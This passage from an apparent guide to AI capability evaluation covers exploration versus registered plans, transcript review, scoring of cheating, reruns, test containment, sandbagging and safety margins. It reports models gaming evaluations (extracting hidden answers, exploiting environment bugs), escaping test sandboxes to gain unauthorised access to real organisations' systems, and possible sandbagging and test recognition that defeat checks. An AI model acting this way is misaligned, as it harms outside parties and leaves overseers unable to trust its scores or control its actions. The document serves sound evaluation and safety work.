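The extra attempts were poor value for finding solutions. The official run cost roughly $20,000, while the extra attempts cost about $200,000 and added only two solutions. They also gave information about reliability, which a single attempt can't provide. Problems 74 and 126 were solved on every attempt. Epoch AI tried 56 of the unsolved problems two to five times each without success, though even three failures on one problem are compatible with a success rate of up to 63 per cent.

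Announcements from developers are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports ten new results from an internal version of Astra and estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. That is about $200 per result, compared with $44,000 per problem solved in Epoch AI's attempts, but the problems were different and Epoch AI's costs include writing every proof in a computer-checkable form. A reader would also need to know how many other problems OpenAI tried and what the failures cost.

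The official score of 3 per cent also soon understated what AI could do with these problems. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, eight weeks after the benchmark's release. Many of the solutions came from a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. These later solutions don't change what Astra did with $300.

### What exactly the plan fixes

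Much of the disagreement arises because people use "fixed plan" to mean different things. A plan can fix every detail of the setup, only how the team will search for a good setup, or only how the team will judge the outcome.

| What the plan fixes | What stays open | What a null result covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts | Nothing about the setup | That setup | The official run of Adamczewski and Bloom |
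| The search procedure, a minimum effort and the analysis | The final prompt, tools and settings | Setups that a similar search would find | The charity's registration |
| The outcome and the analysis | How people use the model | What people like these achieve | The trial by Hong and colleagues |
| The criterion of success | Almost everything else | Very little | The App Store test by Kapoor and colleagues, had it failed |

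The objection that fixed plans miss abilities is strongest when the plan fixes every detail. It is much weaker when the plan fixes only how to search, as AISI's did by leaving the final prompts open. Such a plan can require more exploration than a hurried team would otherwise do. But no plan gives a result for an ability that nobody considered.

The last row also illustrates a weakness of open exploration. Exploration is good at producing successes, but its failures are hard to interpret unless someone recorded how hard the team tried. If the agent had never got its app approved, Kapoor and colleagues would have learned where it got stuck, but they couldn't have concluded much about what agents can't do.

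Vaccaro answers the worry about lost discoveries by saying that registration allows exploration as long as researchers label it. She adds that a surprise gains credibility if a registered follow-up confirms it. She is right, but an evaluator with two weeks and a fixed budget still has to take the time for exploring from other work. Vaccaro also concedes that sticking to a plan can oblige researchers to report analyses that they later recognise as poor.

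Nobody seems to have run a direct experiment on this yet, but one would help to settle the question. Two teams could receive the same model, budget and number of days, with one team following a registered plan and the other exploring freely. If the organisers had trained the model to hide several abilities, they could count how many of these each team found and how many abilities each team reported that the model didn't have.

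### Exploring first and confirming afterwards

In the meantime, a team can explore on development tasks, freeze what it has found, and then measure it on test tasks. The charity used this order in its registration to tune a setup for a question it already had. It also works for an ability that a team finds by accident.

Suppose an engineer at the charity is trying out the agent and sees it do something that isn't in the plan. A change to the calendar library has broken somebody else's appointment-booking program, and the agent has repaired that program too. If it could do this regularly, the charity could offer the repairs as a service, which it decides would be worthwhile if the agent succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

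**Exploring.** The team collects 30 programs that earlier changes to the library had broken. With the original setup, the agent repairs 4. The engineer then tries whatever seems promising, such as other tools, bigger budgets, hints and long conversations with the agent about what went wrong, and only has to log every setup and every piece of help. The best of the 12 setups lets the agent run each broken program's own tests, and with it the agent repairs 15 of the 30.

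The team freezes its plan in a time-stamped document that records the claim, the 25 per cent bar, the winning setup, the analysis and the number of setups it tried. The document also lists the help allowed during the measurement. For example, a person may solve a CAPTCHA or restart a crashed computer but may not comment on the repair. This keeps the human assistance that Kapoor and colleagues want and excludes the kind that misled Nim's trainers.

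In the confirmation stage, a colleague supplies 100 broken programs that nobody on the team has seen. The team runs the winning setup once on each program and runs the original setup for comparison. The winning setup repairs 38 programs and the original repairs 12.

The Wilson interval for 38 out of 100 is 29 to 48 per cent, which is entirely above the bar. The score is lower than the 50 per cent on the development tasks, as expected when a team picks the best of 12 setups. The two setups differ by 26 points, and if both repaired 8 of the same programs, the paired interval is 16 to 36 points. Exploration therefore found a real improvement but overstated its size. A plan that fixed the original setup would have reported 12 per cent, which is correct for that setup but a misleading guide to the agent's ability.

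If the team reads the test transcripts and notices yet another new ability, that finding is exploratory again and needs fresh tasks.

The weak point of the design is that the team may not explore enough. Suppose one setup in 20 would bring out the ability. A team that tries 20 setups at random has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, so more than a third of such teams would find none and go on to confirm a null result. A good engineer does better than random choice, but nobody can say how much better. A null result should therefore come with the exploration log, including the hours and money spent.

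Short access periods make it harder to balance exploration and confirmation. In its early work, AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and are similar to the version the developer will release. Proxies seem better suited to exploration than to confirmation, because a scaffold that helps the earlier version will probably still help the final one, while an exact success rate may not carry over.

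A language model could also do some of the exploring by inventing tasks, attempting them and flagging surprising results. This would widen the search to abilities that no person has imagined, but it would also produce many false discoveries. If the model invents 5,000 tasks that are all beyond it, and the automatic grader wrongly passes one attempt in 100, the team will receive about 50 reports of abilities that don't exist. The team should treat each report as a lead and build new tasks to test any that would affect a decision.

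### When one success is enough

Some findings from exploration need no second stage, and a computer-checked proof is the clearest case. For FrontierMath Erdős, a separate program accepts a proof only if it establishes the exact statement that Epoch AI set, using only the permitted axioms. The agent has no internet access, and there was no published solution it could have memorized. Once the checker accepts a proof from Astra, the hundreds of failed attempts elsewhere don't make it less valid. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that AI's contributions to research mathematics "function as an existence proof" and treats other questions, such as how significant the results are, separately.

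An expert's judgment of a single solution can sometimes be enough to show that a model has an ability. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to solve it. Brian, who had supplied the problem, planned to write up the AI's solution for publication after seeing it. Running the model again would show how reliably it finds the solution, but would add little evidence that it can.

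Before relying on a single success, a team should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

- Has something other than the model's own report confirmed the result?
- Is a lucky pass very unlikely, even allowing for every attempt the team made?
- Did the model do the part that the claim is about, without a person or a published answer supplying it?
- Is the claim only that the model can do this, under these conditions?

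One correct answer to a question with four options doesn't show ability, because guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The GPT-4 story doesn't show what the model can do alone, because people helped it. The App Store test shows that an agent can get a simple app approved with a little assistance, but not that it can make a good one. In the laboratory trial, four people finished the core tasks with language models, which shows that novices with these tools can do it. The trial doesn't show that the tools made the difference, since five people finished without them.

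When the ability is dangerous, a developer should act on a verified success without waiting for the second stage. It can add safeguards immediately and relax them later if the confirmation shows that the success depended on conditions no attacker could arrange.

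## Running the evaluation and checking the runs

With its plan registered, a team still has to carry it out and find out whether each run tested what it was supposed to test. The charity has 200 unseen bug reports for its new agent, and the work could go in this order:

1. The team pilots the whole process, including the scoring, on about ten development reports. It confirms that the tools work, that known good repairs pass and that the test computer can reach nothing outside except the model's provider.
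2. It freezes the setup as registered, and only then receives the test reports.
3. It turns on full logging of every message, tool call, tool output, error, time stamp and token count.
4. It runs all 200 reports without looking at the running total, since a disappointing start would tempt somebody to intervene.
5. It reviews the transcripts.
6. It reruns the tasks that qualify under the registered rules, and no others.
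7. It computes the final score from the logs and accounts for all 200 reports.

Counting the reports at the end is useful because runs do go missing. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a joint guide from AISI, METR, the US center CAISI and others, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) filter out incomplete runs when they prepare logs for analysis. That is reasonable for studying how agents behave, but it can make a success rate misleading, because long runs have more time to break and the hardest tasks may be the ones dropped.

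### What to look for in a transcript

| Problem | Typical signs | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or broken tool | Missing commands, timeouts, tool output that breaks off | Too low |
| Refusal | An apology, or busy work that avoids the task | Too low for a claim about underlying ability |
| Misread instructions | The agent does a different task or answers in the wrong form | Too low if the instructions were unclear |
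| Early surrender | Long summaries, requests for help, no further tool calls | Too low if a better prompt would have kept the agent working |
| Success by an unintended route | A pass in very few steps, or a pass on a hard task after failures on easier ones | Too high |

Teams naturally start by reading the failed runs, which will reveal the first four problems but not the fifth. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling both passes and failures, runs that came close to a limit, and tasks whose scores varied a lot between attempts.

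The best-documented example of a full review is AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025). AISI ran nine models from two developers ten times on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts. The newest model from each developer solved 55 per cent of the tasks at least once. Researchers read some of the failed transcripts, then searched all of them by computer for the problems they had noticed.

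The most serious problem was that a model AISI calls B4 kept refusing the task. About 30 per cent of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95 per cent of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The length of these transcripts could be mistaken for sustained work. B4 usually entered its refusals in the tool for submitting the flag, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on B4's ability in attempts where the model had never engaged with the task. In addition, 31 per cent of another model's transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

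Three models tended to give up early. After trying for a while, they said the task was impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress, although no user was there. Their messages had a median length of nearly 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models, and the long messages tended to appear where the tool calls stopped. AISI also found that one developer's reasoning models had barely used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set reasoning to "high". Teams therefore need to log what the model did as well as the settings they asked for.

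AISI didn't rerun the tasks with these problems fixed, so nobody knows how much higher the scores would have been. B4 might have solved many more tasks, or still failed most of them because it lacked the ability.

### How reliable automated review is

Evaluators can't closely read thousands of long transcripts, so they have language models do much of the reading. AISI's scanner in the 2025 study checked each message separately for one statement at a time, such as a request for more information. Scanning 90 failed transcripts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100 per statement, or somewhat less because successful runs were shorter. AISI only spot-checked the scanner's results and said a statistical check would have been better.

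Dubois and colleagues measured the errors of a scanner that looks for refusals in transcripts. They first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models refused in too many different ways for this to work. They then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled, the model reached an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether there was any refusal. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The model chose the right category 99 per cent of the time.

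These figures are encouraging, but they come from an easy case, since the guide describes refusals as relatively objective. It's also unclear which model achieved the F1 score, because the guide names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and attributes the score to Sonnet 4 in the next. Either way, a team that changes the scanner's model should check the scanner again.

Cheating is harder to detect than refusal. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models read each transcript along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each rates its confidence that the model cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports the cases with an average of at least 5. The description gives no error rates. AISI tested its own cheating monitor on examples that people had found by hand, but it also published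 no error rate and calls its results lower bounds.

A count of flagged runs is hard to interpret without the scanner's error rates. Suppose 2 per cent of 5,000 runs involve cheating, and the scanner catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 90 real cases and 49 false ones, and miss 10. People therefore need to read the flagged transcripts before anyone changes a score, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many cases the scanner missed.

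Reading a small random sample of transcripts can't replace the scanner. If one run in 100 involves cheating, a person who reads 20 transcripts has an 18 per cent chance of seeing a case. On Cybench, a set of 40 security tasks, CAISI found three runs in which GPT-5 solved a task with an answer it found online, one such run by OpenAI's o3, and none by nine other models.

Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well either. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), every model tested tried to cheat in some of the cyber evaluations. The rate ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked about their actions afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their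 written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating hasn't inflated those results.

AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone. A model can spoil a measurement without intending to. CAISI (2025) argues that validity depends on whether the solution went against the evaluator's intent. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that follow the instructions.

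### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270

Finding the cheating still leaves the question of how to score it. METR (2026) ran into this in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the ReAct scaffold. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

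| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How often the model succeeds within the rules |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How often it succeeds when it doesn't cheat |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | How often it gets a pass by any means |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This suits users who have no use for a solution that breaks the rules. However, the resulting score may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly.

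Discarding runs in which the model cheated is neutral only if the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the runs that remain are the ones that were going well, and the score is too high. In Sol's case, discarding also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

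Counting cheating as success credits the model with the tested skill when it has only bypassed the test. Breaking into a grading system takes some skill, but usually not the skill the evaluation is meant to measure.

The treatment of a few runs can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model completes 16 of 20 four-hour tasks. On 20 eight-hour tasks, it succeeds on 11 without cheating, fails 5 and cheats on 4. Its success rate on the eight-hour tasks is 55 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 69 per cent if the team discards those runs and 75 per cent if cheating counts as success. Fitting the same kind of curve as in the earlier time-horizon example gives time horizons of 9, 20 and 113 hours respectively, although only 4 of the 40 runs are treated differently.

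METR didn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement seems fair, but METR's own test contributed little to it.

Someone who chooses the rule after seeing these numbers can pick among results that differ by a factor of more than 20. A developer that wants its model to look safe would count cheating as failure, and one that wants to impress customers would count it as success. METR had a standard rule and also published the results under the alternatives, so readers could see how much the choice mattered. The wording of the task can also affect how often a model cheats, so a team should settle the wording beforehand too.

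The charity's registration covers refusals, crashes and spent budgets but not cheating. The charity should add that a repair counts as a failure if the agent got it by reading the hidden tests or finding the official repair. For a dangerous ability, a developer should register two scores, one with cheating counted as failure and one with it counted as success. As long as the reviewers have found all the cheating, the success rate without the loophole would have been somewhere between the two. If even the higher score is below the threshold, the cheating doesn't affect the decision. If the threshold is between the two scores, the team has to close the loophole and run those tasks again.

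### Reruns and exclusions

Reruns are necessary when a computer crashes, but they can bias a score if the team chooses which runs to repeat by their results. Suppose the charity's agent repairs 160 of the 200 reports, short of the 172 it needs. Somebody reruns 20 of the failures because they "look like glitches". If the agent has an 80 per cent chance on each, about 16 should pass, raising the total to 176, above the threshold. The real gain would probably be smaller, because failed tasks tend to be harder, but it would still come from luck alone.

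Selective reruns can also lower a score. A developer that wants a low score for a dangerous ability could rerun 20 successes that "look lucky" and expect to lose four of them. Excluding tasks can also move the score in either direction. If the charity dropped ten tasks that the agent failed, its score would rise from 80 to 84 per cent, and if it dropped ten that the agent passed, the score would fall to 79 per cent.

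A fair rerun rule describes the fault without mentioning the result, for example "the provider's service returned an error". The team searches for that fault in passed and failed runs alike, reruns every affected task, and keeps the new result even if it is worse. The rule should also limit the number of reruns. The charity allows two restarts and drops any task that still crashes. The team should compare the dropped tasks with the rest, because the score will be too high if most of the dropped tasks are long.

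Some faults take judgement to recognise, and hoping for a certain result may sway a reviewer's judgement. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people who label transcripts to check a scanner shouldn't know what the scanner decided or what result the researcher expects. The same precaution makes sense for reviewers deciding on reruns. A colleague can remove the model's name and the final score from each transcript, cut off the end, and shuffle the transcripts before passing them on.

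Blinding is never complete, because an agent's progress often reveals how the run ended and some models have a recognisable style. One model in AISI's 2025 study used idiomatic or emotional language in about 30 per cent of its messages. A second team therefore helps. Two people sort the same transcripts separately, a third settles the disagreements, and the number of disagreements shows how much the sorting depended on judgement.

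The second opinion should also cover the flags that reviewers dismiss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that people sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers of test runs can be tempted to do the same, especially when a deadline is close.

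### Keeping the test contained

A badly built test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

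OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, but Anthropic's had an open internet connection because Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet, so the models at first assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. In some runs, a model continued even after recognising that a system was real.

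The earliest incident went undetected for about three months, as a letter from Rep. Casar's office points out. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, which was very unlikely to reveal anything so rare. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one of the six runs involved.

AISI had its own incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly to let them download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. That can't fully explain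 the behaviour, because agents misbehaved in some runs even with the instructions they needed.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

Both organisations have since changed how they test. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to take these precautions:

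- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluators check this before every evaluation.
- Under close supervision and without an internet connection, they have the model look for ways out of the environment before the real runs begin.
- They confirm that every task has a solution.
- The prompt lists what is in and out of scope, and puts limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as statements about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
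- A monitor watches each run live, and if the model goes outside the scope, it ends the run and alerts a person.

AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that the intended solution works. Anthropic has also added a broken capture-the-flag task to its pre-release tests, to see how a model behaves when no permitted solution exists. Anthropic's earlier audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

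Several of these precautions also make the scores more accurate. A task without a solution produces a meaningless failure and may push the model to cheat or do something worse. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations and found that models had exploited several faults in the test environments, though without harming outside systems.

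A test sealed off from the internet may underestimate what a model could do for a human attacker, who can go online. Evaluators can reduce the gap by installing common tools in advance or allowing connections to a short list of sites, and they should state in the claim which connections the model had. A live monitor may also stop a run before it finishes. The plan should treat a run that was rightly stopped in the same way as cheating, and allow a restart only if a reviewer who doesn't know how the run was going decides that the monitor raised a false alarm.

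## What high and low scores allow one to conclude

Once a team has checked its runs, the score is a fair record of what the model did in the test. The people who asked for the test usually want to know more, such as whether the model could do the same thing in the real world, or whether they can stop worrying because it can't. Either conclusion requires premises beyond the score, and concluding that the model lacks an ability requires more of them than concluding that it has one.

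### From a high score to real-world ability

The argument from a high score has five premises:

1. The model got its score by doing the work, and not through a leaked answer, a loophole or somebody's help.
2. The score is not mostly luck, including the luck of having picked the best of many setups.
3. The tasks require the ability that the claim is about.
4. The real situation is not harder than the test in a way that matters.
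5. The people the claim concerns can get the same model, tools and budget.

If all five premises hold, those people can use the model to do the real task. Transcripts show whether the model did the work, and fresh tasks guard against luck. The other three premises need evidence from outside the original test, and OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is a good example of a developer collecting it.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a threshold called Critical for cyber attack capability. A model meets it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working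 attacks. Information about those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws in V8 (the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation.

Both sets start from flaws that others had found, but the threshold also requires finding them. During the V8 test, Astra discovered and used two unknown flaws of its own accord. When experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. Opening a web file in the browser was enough to let the attack run commands on the underlying computer.

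This is strong evidence that the tasks required the right ability. It is weaker evidence about whether a real attack would be harder, since a real target may have staff who notice an intruder. The published results also come from a version with Daybreak Blue access, which OpenAI gives to people doing defensive security work, rather than from the default product. They therefore show what Astra can do for somebody with that access. If one of the last two premises fails, as it does here for ordinary customers, the claim becomes narrower but part of it still holds.

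Broad claims about the economy fail more often because of the gap between tests and real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share METR's chart of models completing ever-longer tasks as a sign that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR had already conceded part of the point in its 2024 protocol, writing that the time a person needs for a task "is not a great metric" of its difficulty for models or of its relevance to risk. A model that completes an eight-hour programming task has shown it can do that task, but an employee's day also includes vague requests and colleagues who change their minds.

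### From a low score to inability

The argument for inability has seven premises, and each can fail without lowering or raising the score in a way anyone would notice.

| Premise | What supports it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The failed runs tested the ability. | Reviewers read the transcripts. | Crashes, refusals and broken tasks look like failures. |
| 2. Chance does not explain the failures. | The team did enough runs to put a low upper bound on the success rate. | The model succeeds rarely, and an attacker can keep trying. |
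| 3. The real act requires what the tasks test. | Experts know the routes to harm. | The model finds another route. |
| 4. Better elicitation would not have changed the result. | Several scaffolds, larger budgets and a second team added little. | Nobody tried the setup that works. |
| 5. The model tried. | Its scores fit the trend, and fine-tuning adds little. | It recognises the test and holds back. |
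| 6. The version in use is no more capable than the tested one. | The developer repeats the main tests on the final version. | Training continues after the test. |
| 7. Tools will not improve enough to matter before the next test. | The developer forecasts the gains and schedules a retest. | Somebody publishes a much better scaffold. |

An evaluator who is 95 per cent sure of each premise, with independent doubts about each, can be only about 70 per cent sure that all seven hold. That leaves about a 30 per cent chance that the argument for reassurance has at least one false premise. This is not the chance that the model is dangerous, because the model may lack the ability even if a premise is false.

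METR's 2024 evaluation of o1-preview is an early case of evaluators declining to infer a limit on a model's capabilities from its scores. METR tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on tasks in AI research and in acting autonomously. The two models did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR wrote that it could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do. This was because a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR's roughly ten days of access ended, and the models' reasoning and planning seemed strong.

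The number of fixable failures may make the gap look larger than it was. One METR researcher later explained that METR's category of spurious failures was broad, and with earlier models only about half of them went away with a little effort. Even so, METR was right not to give a bound while its score was still rising. These models are long out of date, but any team whose access ends too early faces the same problem.

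When METR later tested the full o1, it used an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released. A low score on an earlier checkpoint is weak evidence about the final model if training continued in between. The mismatch between test and product in OpenAI's cyber tests of Astra was safer, because the testers had more access than ordinary customers get. To support a claim that a model is unable to do something, the tested version should be at least as capable as any version people will use.

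New software can give a model new abilities even if the model itself doesn't change. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests. The appendix covers dots, always-on agents that run on the same model. Evaluators might have learned little about these agents from testing how well Astra works over a few hours in a chat window.

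Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety non-profit, separates what a human adversary could get out of a model from what the model might do by itself. For the first, evaluators compare their own labour and skill with the adversary's. If a developer pays 100 full-time contractors to elicit a dangerous ability, they probably have more labour and skill than any lone terrorists with access to the model, but not more than the whole community of AI researchers, who will keep publishing better methods. While the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can rerun the tests whenever methods improve and tighten access if necessary. Once it has published the weights, it can still rerun the tests but can no longer withdraw the model, so it needs to forecast much further ahead how much new tools will add to the model's abilities.

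The second question is harder because evaluators then have no human adversary to compare themselves with. According to Barnett and Thiergart, evaluators have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do.

### Models that recognise a test or hold back

A model may work out that it is being tested. This needn't lower its score, since people who know they are taking an exam usually try harder. But a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the ability if it also has a reason to do badly and manages to act on it. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Models do seem to act on beliefs about whether a situation is real. In the incidents Anthropic investigated in 2026, its models at first mistook real computer systems for part of an exercise.

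Some underperformance has more ordinary causes. The Redwood essay gives two examples: a model that avoids harmful tasks even after its developer has trained it to help with everything, and a model that imitates how a person would answer instead of doing its best. A developer can train away such habits if they also appear in ordinary training. An aversion to harm will appear there as long as the training includes some dangerous tasks. This training would not correct a model that held back only on the few tests that matter most, because the model would behave normally everywhere else.

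To argue that a model isn't sandbagging, the essay suggests checking whether it can come up with a sandbagging strategy, whether its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and whether it passes easy tasks and fails hard ones as expected. If three successive models scored 20, 30 and 40 per cent on a cyber test and the next one, which is better at everything else, scored 22, somebody should investigate. According to the essay, a model that holds back on a few tasks leaves a visible dip in its scores, and ordinary training is likely to remove the behaviour if the model holds back on many.

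These checks are weakest for abilities with no established trend. For instance, nobody knows how good a model should be at manipulating its own internal signals to fool a detector, so a low score would not be surprising. The essay also judged that the models of its day were at most borderline able to reason about sandbagging, but this judgment predates the models of 2026 and is no longer very reassuring. Checking the pattern of scores is still useful. METR did this in its report on GPT-5, linked from its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and found that the model's capability profile was similar to those of past models.

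Fine-tuning is a more direct check, but it has gaps too. In one of the essay's examples, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the only task about colluding with other AI systems is among the test tasks, the model could deliberately underperform on it, and no training example would correct this. Training on human demonstrations can also make a model worse if its best strategy differs from the one people use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. A developer that trained them to work like people might lower their results and mistake those results for the limit of what the agents can do.

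It is hard to measure how often models sandbag without being trained to, because successful sandbagging looks exactly like a lack of ability. Any count of detected cases is therefore a minimum. Password-locked models show that sandbagging is possible, but not how common it is in models that weren't trained to do it.

Sandbagging still can't be detected reliably. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, testers could not reliably tell models trained to underperform from ordinary ones. Training on a correct demonstration recovered the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a gain from fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

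Reading a model's written reasoning helps detect behaviour that takes some thought. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes experiments in which models used clues that they could exploit only by reasoning in writing. An automated monitor could almost always detect this from the reasoning. The experiments weren't about sandbagging, but a model that had to work out which wrong answers would look plausible might also reveal this in its reasoning. A model trained to answer badly when a prompt looks like a test might not need to reason in writing.

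Good results on tests of behaviour are also harder to interpret if the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may well behave better, but a model that had learned to spot such traps would also score zero, and OpenAI reports no check for this in its post.

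### Safety margins

Some of the doubts about a low score can be turned into a number. METR's 2024 protocol told developers to adjust the measured score for the gains they expected from further elicitation or training, and to compare only the adjusted score with the threshold. The score was a horizon in hours, a simpler ancestor of METR's current time horizon. METR sorted tasks into seven levels by how long a person needs, starting with one to four minutes, and each level covered tasks four times as long as the one before. An evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds them up to get L. The horizon in hours is then

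H = 4^L/60

One of METR's example agents passes every task at the lowest level, then 94, 80, 50 and 10 per cent at the next four, and none beyond that. Its L is 3.34 and its horizon is about 1.7 hours. The scale is exponential, so each half-level increase in L doubles the horizon.

A developer that has set its threshold at 8 hours might apply a margin as follows. It measures a horizon of 1.5 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.0 to 2.3. Based on earlier models, it expects further elicitation to double the horizon and new tools to add another half before the next test.

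| Step | Central estimate | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 1.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| After further elicitation (× 2) | 3.0 hours | 4.6 hours |
| After better tools (× 1.5) | 4.5 hours | 6.9 hours |
| Threshold | 8 hours | 8 hours |

If elicitation doubles the horizon, the upper end is below 8 hours, so the developer can call the model below the threshold until the next test. The margin, which is the threshold divided by the upper end of the measured interval, is about 3.5, so all later gains together must multiply the horizon by less than that. If elicitation tripled the horizon instead, the upper end would be about 10 hours, and the developer could no longer rule the ability out, even though the measured horizon was less than a fifth of the threshold.

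Whether a low score shows that a model is below a threshold depends on the multipliers used to allow for better later results, and the evidence for those multipliers is poor. A developer can improve it by recording, for each past model, the ratio of the best later result to its own. If those ratios were 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 2.6, it should plan for at least 2.6, because the threshold is meant to guard against the bad case. A margin doesn't cover sandbagging or untested routes to harm, which need separate arguments.

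METR also said that if the interval reaches the threshold, the team should either repeat all the tasks until the interval lies below it, correcting for the repeated checks, or treat the model as above it. METR didn't think it could defend a general rule for setting safeguards based on scores. It offered only one very cautious bound, that a horizon under one hour made a substantial catastrophic risk (above 0.1 per cent) unlikely, even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold. Leading models passed the one-hour mark long ago, so the bound no longer applies to them.

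A single score also doesn't show how a model's success rate varies with task length. Another of METR's example agents completes 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 per cent of tasks at the six levels above the lowest, which gives it a horizon of 2.8 hours. A third agent has a horizon of 8.2 hours but never completes a task of more than 16 hours, while the agent with the 2.8-hour horizon completes one in five of the tasks that take a person weeks. Anyone worried about those tasks should set the threshold directly on the success rate for them.

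### Ruling an ability out, and failing to

OpenAI reached its judgement on Astra in stages. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical at that point, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet it, the first of its models to do so, and released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

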